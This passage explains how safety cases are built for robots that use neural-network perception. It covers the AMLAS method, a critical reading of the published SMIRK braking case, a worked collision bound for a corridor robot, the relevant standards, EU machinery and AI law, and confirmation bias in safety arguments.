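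Even with a good simulator, running more simulations eventually adds little. Increasing the number from 5,000 to 50,000 hardly narrowed the team's interval, because the remaining uncertainty came from the 60 pairs. A rival method sometimes gave narrower intervals, but in the team's tests, these could contain the true value less often than the stated confidence level as the number of simulations grew. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the paired correction to fine manipulation, using simulated scenes reconstructed from real ones.

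A saving of a fifth to a quarter is worthwhile for estimating average performance, but it doesn't make the rate of rare failures practical to measure. Suppose the corridor robot has no collisions in a million simulated runs, and the real and simulated outcomes agree in all 60 pairs. By the rule of three, they could still disagree in up to 5% of rooms, so the engineer can claim only that the real collision rate is below about 5%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 real runs, as many as she would need without a simulator.

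## How is partial evidence combined into a safety case?

Error bounds, calibrated margins, monitors and test runs each cover only part of a robot, so a safety case breaks the claim about the whole robot into smaller claims, each with its own proof, measurement or test. The safety case then has to show that the smaller claims together support the main claim, and which assumptions this depends on.

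### Claim, argument, evidence and assumption

Suppose an engineer claims that the corridor robot is acceptably unlikely to hit a stationary obstacle in an office. She argues that the robot can't hit one if it detects every obstacle in time, knows where it is and brakes as expected. Her evidence for the braking is a series of measured stops. One of her assumptions is that the cleaners mop the floor only at night.

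*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) adopts a common definition under which a safety case applies only to a given application in a given operating environment, so a case for an office doesn't cover a hospital. Engineers often draw a safety case's argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top, smaller claims branching below it and the evidence at the ends of the branches.

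### From the whole robot to perception

A network doesn't move, so the engineer can't test it against the requirement "do not hit chairs" and has to translate that into a requirement on the network's output. For the corridor robot, this requirement might have four parts.

- Obstacles: the network must detect anything on the floor that is at least 10 cm wide and 20 cm high.
- Range: the robot needs 1.2 m to stop, and the network may misjudge distance by 0.2 m, so it must detect the obstacle by 1.4 m. At ten images per second, the robot moves 0.15 m between images. If the network has to detect the obstacle at least once between 2.15 m and 1.4 m, it gets five attempts.
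- Frequency: in at least 99 of 100 corridor layouts, the network must succeed in one of those five attempts for every obstacle.
- Conditions: this applies in offices with the lights on, at up to 1.5 m/s.

The frequency refers to layouts instead of images because misses cluster.

Hawkins and colleagues give an example in which a self-driving car 50 m from a crossing must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct position. They translate this into requirements that the network detect people with at least 93% accuracy and locate them to within 5 pixels. The example clearly shows how a requirement on the car becomes requirements on the network, but it doesn't derive the 93% from an acceptable accident rate.

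### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS, developed at the University of York, is a method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. In its first stage, scoping, engineers decide which of the system's safety requirements the component has to meet. Their decision depends on the rest of the system, so a separate safety scanner can reduce what the component has to achieve. The acceptable level of risk is set outside AMLAS, and engineers build the case on the assumption that the component's requirements are correct.

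In the second stage, engineers turn these requirements into measurable ones, which must cover both performance and robustness. Robustness is how well the network works on inputs that differ somewhat from its training data, such as unusual poses or poor light. Engineers then consult domain experts or run simulations to check that a network meeting the new requirements would make the system safe.

The third stage deals with data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Completeness is the hardest to achieve. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of occlusion. These factors alone give 16,856 combinations, and the team has to justify any gaps. The team also divides the data into three sets, for training, the developers' own tests and final verification.

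In the fourth stage, the team trains the network and records why it chose this design and these settings. In the fifth, people sufficiently independent of the developers test the network on the verification data, which the developers must never see. Developers who saw the data might correct the network's errors on particular images without fixing the general weakness behind them. Mathematical proofs can also count as evidence, but Hawkins and colleagues warn that a proof about small changes in pixel values is little evidence of how well the network performs in rain.

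In the sixth stage, the team puts the network into the complete system and tests it in realistic scenarios. The team also lists the errors it expects from the network and shows that the system tolerates them. The system must also monitor its key assumptions during operation. For instance, if the network was trained only for daylight, the car measures the light level and hands control to the driver at dusk.

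Each stage of AMLAS ends with a written argument citing the documents produced along the way. AMLAS mainly addresses networks that learn from labelled examples before release, and Hawkins and colleagues say engineers should use it only alongside standards for the whole system.

### SMIRK, a complete public example

Companies rarely publish their safety cases, but *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents one in full, along with the software and data. SMIRK is an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians and runs in a car simulator. When the radar predicts a collision within 4 s, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. An anomaly detector, the same kind of autoencoder that Sinha and colleagues use as a monitor, then rejects detections that look too different from the training data. The car brakes only if the detection passes this check.

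The operating domain is deliberately limited to a simple country road on a clear day, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and moves in a straight line. The car drives at up to 70 km/h. Even for this tiny domain, the safety case needed all 34 documents that AMLAS prescribes.

In its hazard analysis, the team rated missing a pedestrian as more severe than braking needlessly, but easier to control because the driver can still brake. This may be why the requirements allow misses in 7% of images but false detections in only 0.1%. The corridor robot has no driver, so its maker couldn't reuse these limits.

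Engineers from a company that had not developed the network tested it on about 209,000 simulated images.

| Share of images or sequences | Limit | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian correctly detected, within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrian missed, within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detection, within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
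| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% (requirement) or 3% (test report) | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network alone produced too many false detections. The anomaly detector solved that problem but made misses within 50 m about 18 times as frequent. Borg and colleagues conclude that the complete system meets all requirements.

The reported figures cast doubt on this conclusion. The written requirement is that at least 99% of five-image sequences contain no more than one miss, but the test report uses a threshold of 97%. The system had more than one miss in 2.3% of sequences, so it meets the 97% threshold but not the required 99%.

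Most of the extra misses also involved one figure, the male road worker. The verification images show him, a woman in business clothes and a child. With the anomaly detector, misses of the road worker rose from 54 to 2,600, which was 92% of the increase. The detector's training images showed people only in casual or business clothes, so it probably rejected him as unfamiliar. All the extra misses occurred within 50 m. If each figure appears in about a third of the images at that range, the system missed the road worker in roughly 8% of his images, more than the permitted 7%. Borg and colleagues checked the limits separately for children, whom they considered the most difficult group, but not for the road worker.

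In the driving tests, the car did brake for the road worker in all four scenarios that included him. The team ran 25 scenarios with pedestrians, chosen from 2,430 combinations so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. The car started braking at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 m ahead, and the car hit them at almost its full speed of 16 m/s. This scenario still counts as a pass because the requirement is to start braking when a collision is imminent. In another 13 scenarios, the car never braked for cones, cubes or other shapes.

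Borg and colleagues list many gaps in their safety case. The simulator contains hardly any objects that the network could mistake for a person, and all simulated pedestrians have the same radar signature. The anomaly detector is unreliable at close range, so the system switches it off within 10 m. Detection is worse for pedestrians partly outside the image, and the requirements leave out people who sit or lie on the road. The team didn't systematically analyse how the case would apply to a real car, and states that nobody should ever use SMIRK in one. The industrial partners feared liability, so the team removed most records of who contributed what.

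### A short case for the corridor robot

The corridor robot's main claim could be that it hits a stationary obstacle on at most a stated share of its trips. Suppose its safety filter provably prevents collisions as long as perception errors stay within the calibrated margin, the robot knows its position to within 0.1 m, and the brakes work. Every collision then requires at least one of these conditions to fail, or an environment to which the calibration doesn't apply. This gives

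P(collision) ≤ P(perception outside its margin) + P(wrong self-location) + P(braking fails) + P(environment unlike the calibration set).

The bound holds even if the failures tend to occur together, because adding their probabilities counts any overlap more than once, which can only overestimate the total. The figures below are illustrative.

| Failure | Evidence | Bound per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Perception outside its margin | calibration on 459 corridor layouts, with the largest error as the margin | 1% |
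| Self-location wrong by more than 0.1 m | 3,000 test trips without such an error | 0.1% |
| Braking fails | hardware rated at one dangerous failure in a million hours, brake test before each six-minute trip | 0.00001% |
| Environment unlike the calibration set | none | no number |

The first three terms add up to about 1.1%. The calibration has a 1% chance of giving too small a margin, and the test trips have a 5% chance of giving too low a bound, so the engineer can be about 94% confident in the total. The total is an average over layouts, so some offices will do worse.

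For a robot that makes 100 trips a day, 1.1% would permit about one collision a day. Not every perception error causes a collision, so the true rate is probably lower, but the engineer has no evidence of how much lower. She can still use the table to decide what to improve. Better brakes would make no noticeable difference, but a safety scanner that detects 95% of the obstacles the network misses would cut the first term to 0.05%.

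The fourth term has no number because the engineer has no sample of the environments she failed to anticipate. The building's owner may install a frameless glass door next month, and she can't estimate how likely that is from calibration runs. An expert could enter 0.1% as a judgement to make the sum look complete, but the least certain term would look as well founded as the brake rating.

She can still act on the fourth term without measuring it. She can limit use to offices that a technician has surveyed for glass, stairs and low tables, and require a new survey after building work. A run-time monitor can stop the robot when images look unfamiliar, although it will miss some unfamiliar situations. Customers can report collisions and near misses, and the company can decide in advance which reports would lead it to withdraw the robots from service. The claim then becomes "at most 1.1% of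 trips in surveyed offices, provided that these measures keep the robot within the conditions of its calibration".

The case also depends on obstacles standing still and on the software implementing the filter correctly. Each of these assumptions needs its own claim and evidence, and the first is false in any occupied office.

### What the standards cover

The older safety standards barely cover whether a network's output is correct. ISO 13849, which defines the performance levels used for safety scanners, and IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, deal with hardware faults and design errors. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at three of its four safety levels. ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, applies the performance levels to functions such as detecting people. None of the three addresses a network that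 fails to detect a chair even though its hardware is working.

ISO 21448, published in final form in 2022, addresses this gap for road vehicles. It covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation, such as when low sun blinds a camera. Developers test the dangerous scenarios they know, search for unknown ones, and estimate how likely the remaining ones are. ISO/PAS 8800 followed in 2024 with guidance on AI in road vehicles, including how to argue that a learned component is safe enough. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case and lists topics the case must cover, but lets the developer set the acceptable level of risk.

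For other machines, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) distinguishes AI inside a safety function from a conventional safety function that guards an AI-controlled machine. It is a technical report with no requirements. A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is to have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, the guidance will include details on machine learning. The part with examples was still a committee draft when voting on it closed in April 2026.

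None of these documents sets a maximum miss rate for perception networks. A manufacturer that follows the process they describe must still justify every number in its safety case.

### European law

The EU's Machinery Regulation covers mobile robots as well as factory machines. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025), most of it applies from 20 January 2027, and machines sold before then fall under a directive from 2006. The regulation requires an independent body to assess any safety component or built-in system that has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and uses machine learning to perform a safety function.

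For a robot maker, a lot depends on the term "self-evolving", as IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* also notes. The term clearly covers a network that keeps learning after the sale. Most perception networks stop changing after training, and it is debatable whether the term covers them. A cautious maker would plan for an independent assessment.

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply to such machines as well, until the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this on 27 July 2026. It moved machinery to the section of the AI Act for products regulated mainly by their own sector's law, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. The French workplace-safety organisation EUROGIP says in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the main technical requirements for high-risk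 AI will become part of the Machinery Regulation. In principle, makers will then need no separate assessment under the AI Act.

The Omnibus also clarifies that a system has a safety function under the AI Act only if its intended purpose, as its provider defines it, is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Automation or convenience alone doesn't count. A network that only steers a robot guarded by a scanner therefore has no safety function, but a network that mutes the scanner does. The Machinery Regulation defines the term separately, but its definition would probably lead to the same result in both cases.

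Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* calls the change concerning because AI increasingly performs functions that used to rely on mechanical guards or human judgement. Supporters can reply that one set of rules is easier to follow and enforce than two. The outcome depends on the technical requirements still to come. Shortly before the Omnibus was adopted, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) expected that makers could rely on standards written for the AI Act until machinery-specific standards exist.

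The January 2027 date did not change. In *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out*, the testing company Intertek advises makers to start their safety case now. Intertek sells such services, but the advice is sound because a maker can't collect thousands of calibration layouts in a few weeks.

### Confirmation bias and weak links

The safety researcher Nancy Leveson has long objected that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had left 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified.

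The weakest step in a long safety case can also be hard to spot. SMIRK's safety case went through formal inspections, independent testing and peer review, yet the published version contains two different limits for the same requirement. A reader who follows the argument finds a document supporting each claim and has little reason to compare the numbers.

Defenders of safety cases have proposed several remedies, including writing counter-arguments into the case. An engineer who claims that the margin covers every chair would add "unless the chair is made of glass" or "unless someone moves it after the robot has mapped the floor", and would have to answer each objection or list it as open. This makes doubts visible only if somebody has thought of them.

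Independent reviewers can think of others, especially if their task is to break the argument rather than confirm that it is complete. Independence alone isn't enough, since the Nimrod's safety case also had an independent adviser. A reviewer of SMIRK would have needed to recalculate the results for each kind of pedestrian.

The strongest remedy is to keep testing the claims after release. UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether a claim in the case still holds. Suppose the corridor robot has a scanner, and the company counts the trips on which the scanner stops the robot for an obstacle that the network missed. If perception leaves its margin on at most 1% of trips, the company should see no more than about 10 such trips in 1,000. If that claim were true and trips were independent, the probability of 20 or more would be only about 0.3%, so the company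 would have to conclude that the claim is wrong or that the robots are working in unfamiliar surroundings. The company would learn this from stops instead of collisions, but the count omits obstacles that the scanner also misses, and it protects people only if the company has committed beforehand to act on it.
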